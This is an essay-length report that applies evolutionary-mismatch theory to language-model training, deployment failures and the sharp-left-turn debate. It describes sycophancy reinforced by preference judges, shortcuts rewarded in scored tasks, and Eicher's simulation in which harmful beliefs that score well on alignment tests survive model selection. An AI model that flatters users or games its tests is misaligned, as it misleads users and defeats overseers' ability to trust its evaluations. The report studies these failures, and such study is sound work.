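# Training data as the environment language models are adapted to, and the failures it predicts in deployment

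## Mismatch in evolutionary medicine, and how a language model is trained

An evolutionary mismatch is a change in an organism's surroundings that stops one of its traits from doing what natural selection shaped it to do. The idea is central to evolutionary medicine, the study of why evolution has left bodies vulnerable to disease. For example, storing fat readily helps people survive periods of hunger, but it makes obesity and diabetes more likely when food is always available. Amatori (2025), in *The Evolutionary Misfit*, traces the field to the early 1990s, when Randolph Nesse and George Williams argued that many human vulnerabilities follow predictably from evolutionary compromises and history. Mid-twentieth-century biologists already called the idea of mismatch "adaptive lag", and Griffiths and Bourrat (2023), in *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch*, date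 the first use of "mismatch" for it to 1988.

A large language model is the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It too acquires its dispositions, or stable tendencies to respond in certain ways to certain kinds of input, under one set of conditions and then operates under another. Developers train it on a vast body of text and on judgments of its answers. Companies then use it to repair software or book travel, on inputs that may look little like the training data. Engineers call any such difference distribution shift, but the term doesn't distinguish the differences that will cause trouble from those that won't. Biologists have spent decades classifying the ways traits fail in new surroundings, and the comparison is useful if their categories predict failures that the general term does not.

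### The environment of adaptedness

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby coined the term "environment of evolutionary adaptedness" in *Attachment and loss* (Bowlby, 1969), a study of the tie between children and their mothers. He started from the point that no system is flexible enough to suit every environment. To call something adapted, one must name a structure, an outcome, and an environment in which the structure attains that outcome. Bowlby gave the example of a small car built for London, whose size, braking and turning circle make it convenient there. Whether it would also serve on a motorway, on an Alpine road or in the Sahara has to be checked for each. Until somebody has checked, Bowlby thought it wise to assume that the car's environment of adaptedness is limited to London's streets.

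Bowlby took the environment of adaptedness to be the one the designers had in mind for a man-made system, and the one in which its ancestors evolved for an animal. A language model fits neither description neatly. Engineers build it with uses in mind, but they do not write down its dispositions one by one. Those dispositions come from training and depend on the text and feedback used in it. A model's environment of adaptedness is therefore the distribution of data and feedback it was trained on, even if its makers intended it for a different setting. How closely training resembles natural selection is a separate question.

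Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The past explains the present*, defined the human environment of adaptedness as a statistical composite. It consists of the properties of ancestral surroundings that were relevant to a given trait, weighted by how often ancestors met them and how much they mattered for reproduction. They rejected the picture of it as a place, usually the African savannah. Different properties are relevant to different traits, so each adaptation has its own environment, and the one for the human eye differs from the one for language. Because the composite can include any amount of variation, this definition partly answers Amatori's caveat that humans never had a single ancestral environment but a mosaic of habitats and ways of life.

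Tooby and Cosmides applied the idea to Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children who grew up together in small groups later showed little sexual interest in one another, although they would have made suitable partners. Among foragers, a shared early childhood was a reliable cue of kinship, meaning an observable sign of something people cannot observe directly. A mechanism that dampened attraction in response to this cue would have reduced inbreeding. In the kibbutz, the cue was present among children who were not kin. The explanation requires an account of the ancestral conditions, the mechanism they produced and the present surroundings. It does not require the avoidance to bring any benefit today, and Tooby and Cosmides criticised researchers who would look for one.

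### Four ways for a trait to fail

Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, defined mismatch in terms of function. A trait's selected effects are the effects that led natural selection to spread or preserve it. Mismatch is any change in the environment that prevents the trait from producing those effects or makes it worse at producing them. Mismatch in this sense need not be harmful. Mice have ways of escaping cats, and where there are no cats, the mice don't use them and are better off. An earlier definition, by Elisabeth Lloyd, David Sloan Wilson and Elliott Sober, covered only detrimental cases. Cofnas objected that the same change can have both good and bad effects. Living indoors and wearing clothes makes people who can tan more likely to get sunburned, but may still be good for them on the whole.

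Griffiths and Bourrat put the comparison in a general form. Take a trait P, its actual environment E_m, a reference environment E_r and a measure of success f. There is a mismatch when

f(P, E_m) < f(P, E_r).

In medicine, f is usually reproductive fitness, and E_r is the environment of evolutionary adaptedness. If f instead measures how well the trait produces its selected effect, the inequality comes close to Cofnas's definition, and the mice count as a case of mismatch even though they thrive. The choice of f can therefore determine whether a case counts as mismatch. This is a problem for language models because the score that training rewarded and the result a user wants are different measures.

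Cofnas sorted mismatches by where the failure occurs. A trait may fail to develop. For example, thalidomide in the womb can keep human arms and hands from forming well enough to grasp. Or a trait may develop normally but no longer work. Peppered moths in England were nearly all white with black spots, a pattern that hid them against lichen-covered trees. In the mid-1800s, factory pollution killed the lichen and exposed the dark bark, so the pattern no longer hid the moths, even though it developed as before.

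Cofnas also puts some learned behaviour in the same category as the moths' behaviour. Cats in their natural environment learn to hunt when they are hungry. A housecat may learn instead that offering a paw brings a treat. The cat gets its reward and eats well, but its learning mechanism no longer performs its function, because it does not produce the behaviour for which selection preserved it.

Other traits respond to the state of the world, so the organism has to represent its surroundings, and that representation can be wrong. A jackdaw raised by a human will court humans at maturity, though not the one who raised it. In the wild, whoever feeds a young jackdaw is a good guide to what a mate looks like. Cofnas also counts the effect of supernormal stimuli as misrepresentation. These are exaggerated inputs that draw a stronger response than anything natural. Biologists call it an evolutionary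 trap when a once reliable cue now leads an animal to a harmful choice.

An organism can also represent its surroundings correctly but respond to them badly. Cofnas takes an example from the ethologist Konrad Lorenz, in which a cat is shut in a room with live mice that arrive one after another and cannot escape. At first the cat stalks, pounces, kills and eats. After several mice it kills without eating, then catches mice and lets them go, and finally only stalks. The cat still recognises mice correctly. The strength of each of its drives matches how often the cat needs it outdoors, where prey may escape at any stage and a cat has to stalk far more often than it kills. The room has changed those frequencies. The jackdaw's mistake and the cat's both look like behaviour that achieves nothing, and only evidence about what the animal represents can distinguish them.

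### What it takes to show a mismatch

Stories of this kind are easy to invent. The best known, the "thrifty genotype" hypothesis about fat storage, drew the criticism, as Amatori recounts, that it overestimated how frequent famines were and how strongly they selected. Lea, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility*, set three criteria:

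1. The condition is more common or more severe in the new environment than in the ancestral one.
2. It depends on a specific environmental variable that differs between the two.
3. Researchers can show a molecular or physiological mechanism by which the change produces the condition.

Researchers cannot examine people from the Pleistocene, so as a proxy for the ancestral environment they study small societies that live by foraging, herding or farming for their own needs. Lea and colleagues warn that these societies are not themselves ancestral.

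Prevalence data support classing heart disease as a mismatch disease. Rates are remarkably low in subsistence-level groups, whose blood pressure and cholesterol rise little with age. Comparing these groups with Americans is weak evidence on its own, because they also differ in many other ways, including medical care and age structure. Studies of industrialising societies are more persuasive because they find the difference within a single population.

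Exercise is the specific variable with the best evidence. People in subsistence-level communities get five to ten times as much daily physical activity as adults in postindustrial societies. Estimates for the Hadza of Tanzania and the Tsimane of Bolivia both exceed 900 minutes a week. Lea and colleagues report that people in industrialised countries who are as active as those in subsistence-level communities have similarly low rates of heart disease. Exercise is surely not the whole cause, because diet and social conditions differ too, and people who choose to exercise that much are unusual in other ways.

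There is less evidence on mechanism. Physiologists know that vigorous activity raises the production of nitric oxide, makes arteries more elastic and reduces inflammation. Lea and colleagues set a stricter standard at the genetic level. They require a variant that has a history of selection, was beneficial or at least harmless in the old environment, and damages health in the new one. They find only a handful of clear cases across all diseases.

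One of these is the gene APOL1, which codes for an immune protein that kills trypanosomes, the parasites that cause sleeping sickness. *The double-edged sword of evolution* (Kruzel-Davila and Skorecki, 2017) explains that two variants of the gene, G1 and G2, offer different levels of protection against the disease and raise the risk of chronic kidney disease. *APOL1 renal risk variants have contrasting resistance and susceptibility associations* (Cooper, Ilboudo et al., 2017) cites evidence that strong selection spread the variants within the last 10,000 years. About 13% of African Americans carry two risk copies. Sleeping sickness does not occur in the United States, so carriers there face the kidney risk without benefiting from the protection.

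*Molecular Mechanisms of APOL1-Associated Kidney Disease* (Delrue, Speeckaert and Speeckaert, 2026) reports that the variant proteins are toxic to podocytes, cells that form part of the kidney's filter. The proteins damage the cells' mitochondria and let potassium leak out. Yet most people with two risk copies never develop overt kidney disease. The disease usually requires a second trigger, above all an immune reaction that releases interferon, a signalling protein that sharply increases APOL1 production. Untreated HIV is such a trigger. In some studies of people with HIV, those with two risk copies had more than twenty times the odds of developing a severe kidney disease that the virus causes. HIV did not exist when the variants spread, which strengthens the case for a mismatch.

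Evidence from West Africa weakens the mismatch account. *APOL1 Bi- and Monoallelic Variants and Chronic Kidney Disease in West Africans* (2024) compared people in Ghana and Nigeria with and without kidney disease. Citing this work, the US National Institutes of Health (2024) reported in *Genomic variants that increase risk of kidney disease* that even one risk copy significantly raises the risk, whereas Delrue and colleagues still describe the danger as largely confined to people with two. If the variants injure kidneys in West Africa as well, the harm did not begin with the move to America. The finding does not refute the mismatch account, because present-day Ghana and Nigeria are not the ancestral environment. But it makes it seem more likely that the variants were already harmful there and have since lost the benefit that offset the harm.

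A mismatch explanation is called for when the rate of error rises as the surroundings change. A single error, even a harmful one, does not prove that the environment has changed. For example, some water fleas grow armour when they detect chemicals from predators, and occasionally one grows it and then lives in a pool without predators. Griffiths and Bourrat point out that such errors occur at a predictable rate within the environment of adaptedness, because cues are noisy and even the best possible rule for responding to them sometimes fails.

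### How a language model is trained

Training starts with the pretraining corpus, a collection of web pages, books and computer code that runs to trillions of tokens. A token is a word or a fragment of one. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token which really comes next becomes more probable. The quantity that training reduces is the loss,

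L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where x_t is the token at position t and the sum runs over the corpus. Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.25. With natural logarithms, that token adds about 1.39 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9 it would add about 0.11.

Every token counts once, so a pattern that occurs a million times has far more weight than one that occurs twice. Developers shift the balance when they filter the corpus or repeat the parts they value. Training resembles the composite of Tooby and Cosmides, except that it weights patterns by their frequency and not by their consequences. Mispredicting a digit in a drug dosage adds the same loss as mispredicting one in a football score, if the model gave the correct digit the same probability in both cases.

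After pretraining, a model continues documents. Given a question, it may produce more questions, as a web page might. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers usually begin with demonstrations, which are example conversations with good answers, and the model again learns to predict the next token in them.

Preference training follows. People, or another AI model with written instructions, read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. From many such choices developers train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score r. In the standard formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

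P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about an 88% chance. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the language model's earlier behaviour. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs.

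Developers also train models on tasks that a program can score, such as mathematics problems with known answers or software that must pass tests. This is reinforcement learning, as is training against a reward model. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at one task, and training raises the probability of attempts that score above the average and lowers the probability of the rest. If two attempts in eight pass, the average score is 0.25, so each pass counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. The adjustment typically applies to the whole attempt, so a lucky guess or a shortcut in a passing attempt becomes more likely along with the sound steps.

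This report uses "judge" for whatever evaluates a model's outputs to train it, whether a human rater, a reward model or an automatic grader. Post-training adds the consequences that pretraining lacks, but only as the judge measures them.

### From answering to acting

In a chat, the model produces an answer and a person decides what to do with it. In an agentic setting, the model takes actions. A surrounding program supplies a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a command, and the program runs it and adds the result to the model's context, which is the text its next output depends on. This cycle repeats, sometimes for hundreds of steps.

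When a language model works as an agent, its actions affect its later inputs. During pretraining, the next passage is the same whatever the model predicted. But an agent that deletes the wrong file at step ten has to work in the altered directory from step eleven on. Some of its actions are irreversible, and often no person or program is checking the result. Developers now train models on agentic tasks, so current models have some experience of acting with tools. But those tasks are limited to ones that developers could build, run thousands of times and score, and there is little reason to think they are a representative sample of the work users give to agents.

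A model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use. It can adjust to what its context contains, somewhat as an animal's physiology adjusts to a cold day, but its lasting dispositions change only when developers train it again. Whether a disposition fails to develop, in Cofnas's sense, therefore depends on what training contained. Deployment can make a developed disposition useless, give it a misleading cue, or present occasions for it too often or too rarely.

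Lea and colleagues' criteria apply to language models with little change. A failure is a good candidate for a mismatch if it is more frequent in deployment than on inputs like those in training, it depends on an identifiable feature that differs between the two, and someone can show how training produced the disposition responsible. A model's training environment is easier to study than the human environment of adaptedness, which anthropologists must reconstruct from bones, genomes and a few living societies. A laboratory that holds a training corpus can count what is in it, change it and train another model. Outsiders rarely can, because the leading developers do not publish their training data.

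## Which parts of training act as the selecting environment

The corpus, the judges and the scored tasks each select for something different in a language model. Developers then choose which trained model to release, and often build its successors from it. A disposition's strength may come from one of these sources of selection or from several with conflicting effects.

### Goal, environment and limits

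In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that the way to understand a system's quirks is to ask what problem it developed to solve. Clark's nutcracker, for example, stores thousands of seeds each year and does better on tests of spatial memory than the related scrub jay, which relies less on stored food. Following the psychologist John Anderson, McCoy and colleagues describe such a problem by three factors: the system's goal, the environment in which it pursues that goal, and its computational limits. For a language model, these are the training task, the training distribution, and the architecture, or design, of the neural network.

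Each factor can cause problems on its own. Human backs ache partly because our body plan evolved for walking on four legs and we now walk on two, which is a change of task. A taste for fatty food does harm because the food supply has changed. The blind spot in human vision comes from the way the optic nerve leaves the retina, which is a limit of the eye's "architecture". McCoy and colleagues count all three as mismatches, but the blind spot doesn't satisfy Griffiths and Bourrat's inequality, because ancestral humans had it too and the eye performs no worse now than it did then. Language models have similar limits. They receive text as tokens rather than letters, in training as well as in deployment, which makes some spelling tasks awkward. Such a failure may call for a different design, but it isn't evidence that the environment has changed.

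McCoy and colleagues analysed only next-token prediction and left the later training on human preferences for future work, because they conjectured that the much longer first phase does more to shape a model's basic nature. But a phase's length is a poor guide to how much it shapes any particular disposition. The corpus contains both polite and rude replies to the same question, and a modest number of demonstrations can make one manner dominant. Reinforcement learning on scored tasks also takes up far more of training now than it did in 2023. It therefore makes sense to describe the goal and the environment separately for each phase, though all phases share the same architecture.

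| Layer | Goal | Environment | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus | Predict the next token | Web pages, books and code | The weights, slightly, with every batch of text |
| Judges | Win the judge's preference | Requests the developers collected, and the verdicts on the answers | The probability of whole answers |
| Scored tasks | Pass the automatic check | Problems that developers could build and score | The probability of whole attempts |
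| Release | Do well on developers' tests and with customers | Test suites, trial users and rival models | Which models stay in use and have successors |

### A separate environment for each disposition

Tooby and Cosmides held that each adaptation has its own environment, which the anthropologist William Irons proposed calling the "adaptively relevant environment". Moving from a forest to a city changes this environment for appetite but not for the sense of balance, because gravity is the same in both places.

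A model's tendency to go along with what users believe or ask shows how this works. The pretraining corpus contains both agreement and argument, so the model learns to continue either. Demonstrations then show an assistant following instructions, most of which deserve to be followed. Judges reinforce this tendency because people tend to like answers that agree with them. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, cites research by Sharma and colleagues in which assistants trained on human feedback favoured responses that matched a user's beliefs over truthful ones.

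Scored tasks probably affect deference less, since a program that checks a mathematics answer accepts the same number whatever the user thinks. They would discourage deference if the problems came with wrong hints, and encourage it if the hints were always right. The choice of which model to release could also encourage or discourage it, because customers may enjoy an agreeable model while a developer's tests may penalise it.

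The relevant environment for deference is thus a small part of the training data: the exchanges in which a user had a view or a wish, including how often the user was right and how the judge reacted when the model disagreed. Deference should go wrong where users are wrong more often than they were in training, or where text that resembles a user's request comes from someone else, such as the author of a web page an agent has opened. The disposition to write working code depends on other parts of the data and should hardly be affected by a change in who the users are, so the same deployment can be familiar for one disposition and new for another.

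A laboratory can look for the part of training responsible for a model's deference by measuring deference after each stage. A jump after preference training would suggest that the judges' preferences caused it, but that stage might only have brought out a tendency the model learned from the corpus. A better test is to train a second copy without preference training, or with different judgments, and compare the two.

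### Selection among models

Choosing which model to release is the part of training that most resembles natural selection. Whole models differ, developers favour those that test well, and the favoured models leave descendants when developers start a new model from their weights or train it on their outputs. Eicher simulated this process. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has a value v, its real effect on the world, and a signal a, its effect on the model's score in an alignment test. Eicher calls a belief deceptive, without implying any intention to deceive, if it does harm but scores well (v < 0 and a > 0).

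In the simplest version, v and a follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero with correlation ρ. Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

R = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π.

If the test is uncorrelated with real value, a quarter of all beliefs are deceptive. The share is still about 10% at a correlation of 0.8, and it reaches zero only when the correlation is perfect.

Models then reproduced with a probability proportional to e^(βF), where F is a model's test score and β is the strength of selection. Deceptive beliefs made up about 35% of the final population when the correlation was zero, more than the quarter expected at the start, and none remained when it was perfect. Average real value rose from about zero to 0.40 across that range, but average test scores stayed between about 0.39 and 0.43, so no one could have told from the scores alone whether the test was excellent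 or worthless.

Eicher also let beliefs change at random between generations, to represent fine-tuning and new data. Under strong selection, this raised the average score from 0.70 to 0.96, while real value stayed slightly negative. Updating the test questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered real value when used alone. Making the test better at detecting harm reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered scores. Combining both remedies with random change did best, raising real value and cutting the deceptive share by 8.7 points without significantly lowering scores.

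The simulation is evidence about how selection by an imperfect test works, but not about how often real release decisions go wrong, because Eicher set the correlation between score and value by hand and used no data from real releases. Real developers also choose among far fewer candidates. Picking one model out of eight supplies at most three bits of information, a tiny fraction of what a corpus of trillions of tokens supplies, so release decisions are unlikely to build a complex disposition. They can still select between candidates that differ in something no earlier stage scored, and small effects may add up if each model inherits from the last.

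### Whether modern humans are a trained system in a new environment

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) rejects a comparison between human evolution and AI training. Writers on AI safety have used the comparison to argue that a "sharp left turn" is coming, in which an AI's abilities suddenly grow across many fields while the training that kept its aims acceptable stops working. They argue that evolution "trained" humans to spread their genes, and humans then invented contraception.

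Pope notes that natural selection changes genes, which set up a brain that learns for itself rather than specifying adult behaviour. What the brain learns is lost at death unless culture passes some of it on. At a conservative estimate of two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while selection adjusts the genes once. An ancestral forager and a modern city-dweller are therefore two training runs of a similar learning system on different data. Comparing them does not show what happens when one trained system receives unfamiliar inputs.

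AI training has no such split between a slow outer process and a fast inner one. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, works directly on the network that produces the behaviour, using data the model's designers chose. Pope compares evolution to a fictional carmaker whose cars sometimes exploded because it used landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn nothing about their own fuel tanks from those explosions.

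This objection means that contraception, like much other human behaviour, is not a clear example of mismatch, but it does not apply to every mismatch. People's APOL1 variants and a peppered moth's pattern are not learned. Even where learning is involved, people inherit some part of the learning system, such as the pleasure they take in sweet food, and that part does operate in surroundings where it has no history of selection.

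Developers train a language model's weights on one distribution and then deploy the same weights on another, a description that Pope says does not fit humans. We can't determine from human history how badly such a model will behave, but the structure of a mismatch is easier to see in the model than in a person.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, accepts the idea of fresh training runs for the sake of argument but is not reassured by it. If everything depends on the details of the data and training conditions, then developers who keep training more capable systems on new data and by new methods cannot assume that earlier good results will carry over. Mowshowitz also argues that human history is some evidence, because if civilisation had developed gradually and people had turned out to strive consciously for genetic fitness, it would have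 been unreasonable not to revise one's expectations about AI.

Pope answered that the sudden rise in human abilities is almost no evidence that learning systems in general tend to produce such jumps. An observation E supports a hypothesis H to the extent that the ratio P(E | H) / P(E | not H) exceeds 1. Pope holds that, given how evolution and culture work, the human jump was nearly certain even if learning systems have no such general tendency, so the ratio is close to 1. Mowshowitz conceded that he had read one of Pope's claims too broadly, but maintained that a difference in causes weakens an inference without eliminating it. Both agree that changing the training data changes a system's dispositions, which is the point that matters most for mismatch.

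Steven Byrnes reworked the comparison in a later review of the debate, which *A lens on the sharp left turn* presents as a way to combine the rival views. Byrnes replaces evolution with a fictional designer, Ev, who builds humans 100,000 years ago. The genome corresponds to the program that trains a model, and a human lifetime corresponds to the training. Ev gives people drives that lead to sensible behaviour in Pleistocene Africa, tests them there, and leaves. When she returns, she finds people eating ice cream, exploring video-game landscapes from indoors and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. People still have the drives, which used to produce roughly fitness-maximising behaviour even though nobody wanted fitness itself. The lack of that desire mattered more as people gained the power to remake their surroundings.

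Ev's humans learn throughout their lives without her supervision. A released model's weights normally stay fixed, and its developers can watch it and retrain it. Byrnes calls supervision an important difference and directs the argument at future systems that would keep learning without limit. The narrower lesson for present models is that a score that tracked good work on the training tasks may stop tracking it once an agent has options those tasks lacked.

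### Whether humans abandoned what they were selected for

Kaj Sotala also disputes the premise that natural selection optimised humans for fitness. Selection favours particular traits, and which traits it favours depends on the circumstances. Pollution favoured dark peppered moths, and cleaner air later favoured light ones.

Sotala imagines a breeder who likes light moths and chooses which of 100 moths may breed. The 120 copies of a "light" gene variant become 5,400, and the 80 copies of the "dark" variant become 2,600. Dividing the later numbers by the earlier ones gives fitnesses of 45 and 32.5. These figures measure how strongly the breeder favoured lightness, so it would be odd to say the breeder was aiming at fitness.

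On this account, selection gave people separate desires for sex, for having children and for looking after them, among others. Foragers limited the size of their families long before modern contraception, in some societies by infanticide. In one 2022 survey, 78% of respondents either had children or wanted them. Sotala concludes that humans still largely pursue what selection made them pursue. He takes this as weak evidence that an AI trained towards one constant goal would keep to it, but he advises caution about any argument from analogy.

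The commenter leogao replied that the problem was the desires' consequences, not their persistence, because drives that once reliably led to surviving offspring now do so much less reliably. Sotala accepted this and agreed that a behaviour, once it exists, continues regardless of the purpose behind the process that created it. He still rejected the stronger claim that human history gives good reason to expect an AI's behaviour to depart from its training until it is unrecognisable.

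Mismatch means that a disposition persists while its consequences change, so Sotala's argument is compatible with the modest form of the comparison. It also shows why we have to be specific about what training favoured. Preference training favours answers that judges liked, on the requests they saw. A model that flatters a user is still doing what training favoured and has not abandoned a goal of serving human values.

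### Evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch

Biology has a counterpart to Pope's distinction between one system in two environments and two systems raised differently. Griffiths and Bourrat sort mismatches by the timescale on which an organism adapts. In an evolutionary mismatch, the genes lag behind changes in the surroundings. In a developmental mismatch, an organism grows up adjusted to conditions other than those it later lives in. A physiological mismatch involves short-term responses, as when an animal in a safe place has high levels of the stress hormone cortisol because it has detected signs of danger.

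Type 2 diabetes has proposed explanations on two of these timescales. The "thrifty genotype" hypothesis attributes it to genes that suited an ancestral diet. The "thrifty phenotype" hypothesis attributes it to conditions in the womb. A foetus whose mother is badly nourished develops a body suited to scarcity, and if food is later plentiful, that body is prone to diabetes and obesity. The genotype hypothesis therefore predicts that everyone who carries the genes and eats a modern diet is prone to diabetes, while the phenotype hypothesis predicts this for people whose early and later conditions differ.

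The timescales can also interact. Infants form their tastes from the flavours in milk, which works when the milk carries the flavours of the mother's diet. Formula lacks the taste of vegetables, so children raised on it may learn to avoid them. Because the inherited rule for learning is applied in a new environment, many individuals develop the wrong preferences. Griffiths and Bourrat call this an evolutionary developmental mismatch, as distinct from occasional errors like the water flea's.

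Evolution, development and physiology each have a rough equivalent in language models. Pretraining and post-training resemble development, because they shape a single model before it is deployed. Adjusting to the text in its context resembles physiology. Evolution corresponds to the slower process in which developers keep some models and training methods and drop others. Most failures in deployment would then be developmental mismatches. However, a foetus relies on an evolved rule that uses early conditions to forecast later ones, whereas a model's developers make that forecast when they choose the training data.

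### What survives if training is closer to development

*Two Different Mismatches* (Hoogland and Ploeger, 2022) reviews the evidence that differences between early and later living conditions cause disease, and judges it strong in animals and mixed in humans. In one experiment, researchers raised female mice in stressful or enriched conditions, then placed some of each group in aversive surroundings and some in pleasant ones. Mice whose adult conditions matched their early ones were more social, less anxious and better at coping with stress than mice whose conditions changed.

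Several human studies instead support the rival idea that stress accumulates, with hardship in childhood and in adulthood each worsening outcomes. Researchers who study people have to rely on correlations, and Hoogland and Ploeger suggest that confounding factors and large individual differences may explain the mixed results.

The same ambiguity affects language models. A model that fails in deployment may have learned from data that suited a different setting, or it may have learned from poor data and be worse everywhere. The design of the mouse experiment can separate these explanations. Train one model on data of type A and another on type B, and test both in both settings. If f(X, Y) is the performance of a model trained on X and used in Y, a mismatch predicts

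f(A, A) + f(B, B) > f(A, B) + f(B, A).

Suppose the matched models each succeed at 80% of tasks and the mismatched ones at 60%. The matched scores add up to 160 and the mismatched scores to 120, so the fit between training and use matters. If A is simply better data, the model trained on it might score 80% in both settings and the other model 60% in both. The matched and mismatched scores would then each add up to 140. Researchers can run this experiment much more easily on models than on people.

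A contributor to the online discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* argues that brains are a better analogy for deep learning than evolution is. That seems right for pretraining, which adjusts a single model directly instead of breeding rival models and keeping the winners. Reinforcement learning is closer to selection because it favours some attempts over others, but it does so within a single network, much as an animal repeats what brought it food. Cofnas's term "selected effect" therefore applies fairly literally to scored tasks and release decisions, and only loosely to the corpus.

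Mismatch explanations can apply to learned dispositions as well as genetic ones, as the earlier example of the housecat that offers its paw for treats suggests. But we cannot infer from the gap between human desires and genetic fitness how large a gap to expect between a model's behaviour and its developers' intentions.

If training works like an organism's development, a failure should shrink in the next model once the training data resemble the intended use. Genes may lag behind a new environment for many generations, but a mismatch between early and later conditions can end with the first generation raised in the conditions it will live in. A failure that persists after the data have been matched to the use probably has another source, such as the architecture, the tests developers use to choose among models, or weights and outputs carried over from an earlier model.

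## Tasks, answers and dangers whose frequency changes between training and use

The simplest change a language model can meet in deployment is a change of frequency. Something rare in its training data may become common, even if nothing in its inputs is new. Lorenz's cat faced this kind of change when mice kept arriving in a closed room. A model may more often be given rare tasks, such as writing in an obscure programming language, or need to give answers that are correct but unusual. The requests it receives may also be dangerous far less often than those it was trained to refuse.

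### Which distinctions a model learns to make

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, worked out which differences between situations a model must register to predict text as well as possible. The theory assumes a finite set of states of the world, each of which gives rise to its own patterns of text. A model either keeps two states apart or merges them, and if it merges them it makes the same predictions for both. The lowest loss that a given grouping of states allows is

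L* = H(Y | C, W) + E[Σ π_x JS_x(C)],

where Y is the next token, C the context before it and W the state of the world. H is the entropy, the unpredictability that remains even for a predictor that knows the state. No model can get below it.

The other term is the penalty for merging states. The sum runs over the groups of merged states, π_x is the probability of group x, and E averages over the contexts in the training data. JS_x is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the states in group x differ in the text they lead to. It equals the entropy of the states' average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. The term is zero exactly when the model separates every pair of states that the training contexts distinguish.

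Suppose two equally common file systems look the same in almost all text, but users can usually restore a deleted file on one and usually can't on the other. Where the difference matters, the next token is "yes" with probability 0.9 for the system that allows recovery and 0.1 for the other. A model that treats the two systems as the same predicts 0.5 for both. Its expected loss in these contexts is 1 bit, compared with about 0.47 bits for a model that distinguishes them, so merging the systems adds about 0.53 bits. If these contexts make up 0.1% of training tokens, merging adds an average of about 0.0005 bits per token. An agent that tidies people's disks might meet them in half of its work, where merging would add about 0.27 bits per token, 500 times as much.

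A perfectly trained model with unlimited capacity would still learn the difference, because 0.0005 is more than zero. Dalla Riva therefore adds a pressure towards simplicity, with strength β. Splitting a group into two parts is then worthwhile only if

E[JS] > β h(λ),

where λ is one part's share of the group and h(λ) = −λ log λ − (1 − λ) log(1 − λ). For two equally likely states, h is 1 bit. With β at 0.01, the file systems merge at their training frequency, although the same β would keep them apart at their frequency in deployment. Dalla Riva does not claim that ordinary training follows this rule exactly. But some such pressure is plausible in any network with limited capacity, and it would remove the distinctions that save the least loss, however much they matter to a user.

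If no training context separates two states, a model can merge them without increasing its training loss. Even a model with the best possible training loss may then do badly in a deployment that separates them. Dalla Riva derives a minimum excess loss for such a pair, assuming the model groups states in the simplest way that is optimal for its training data. This minimum is the pair's combined probability times the average divergence between the two states' predictions in deployment. Training also doesn't determine how a model responds in contexts missing from its training data, so two models with equally good training scores can behave differently there.

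If a model with fixed weights treats two states alike in every possible context, no prompt can make it distinguish them. This is true almost by definition, but it helps separate failures where the model lacks a distinction from failures where it has one but doesn't use it. Writing out intermediate steps can help a model use a distinction it already has, but a missing one requires different training.

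The theory is more specific here than the general idea of distribution shift. Excess loss of this kind arises only in contexts where states the model has merged lead to different text, so a deployment can look very different from the training data without causing any.

### Experiments with very small models

Dalla Riva tested the theory on neural networks small enough to check exhaustively. The states of the world were languages, represented by translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto*. On finite data sets built from these texts, the excess loss equalled the Jensen–Shannon term, as the proof requires. As β rose, the languages of the *Commedia* merged in the order predicted from the threshold, and those of the *Manifesto* did so with one exception.

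Networks trained on English, French and German predicted Italian and Finnish less well. Their predictions were worst, and varied most between networks, on the Voynich manuscript, which is written in an undeciphered script. This fits the theory but hardly tests it, since almost any account of learning predicts that unfamiliar text will be harder.

In a more informative experiment, Dalla Riva trained networks on code in the programming language Lisp, where every opening bracket needs a matching closing one, and varied how much of the code kept its brackets. He then measured how much lower each network's loss was on valid code than on code with its brackets shuffled. The difference was −0.002, effectively zero, with no brackets in the training data, 0.46 with brackets in a tenth of the code, and 0.78 with brackets throughout. Keeping brackets in a tenth of the code therefore produced more than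 half of the effect, although no one had labelled any code as valid or invalid.

Dalla Riva then simulated selection among training recipes. Those that produced better scores on this test left more descendants, and over 25 generations the average share of code with brackets rose from 0.47 to 0.89. Developers who test for a distinction that their corpus barely supports can therefore come to favour corpora that support it, even if they never identify the cause.

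These experiments do not show how large the effect is in a commercial model. Nobody can list all the states that such a model merges, and its training may not come close to the optimum. An excess of 0.27 bits could result in either a few clumsy phrases or a deleted archive.

### Common and rare versions of one task

Evidence from full-sized models goes back to 2023, when McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading models, on tasks that a simple rule solves. Anyone following the rule should do equally well on common and rare versions of a task, but the researchers expected a system trained to predict web text to do better on the common ones.

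A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. McCoy and colleagues told language models the shift, showed them an example and asked them to decode 100 sentences from a news site. All 25 shifts require the same procedure, but people mostly use three of them. People on online forums hide spoilers with a shift of 13, Julius Caesar used 3, and 1 is the obvious choice for explaining the idea. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13. It scored below 3% on every other shift, including 2% on a shift of 2.

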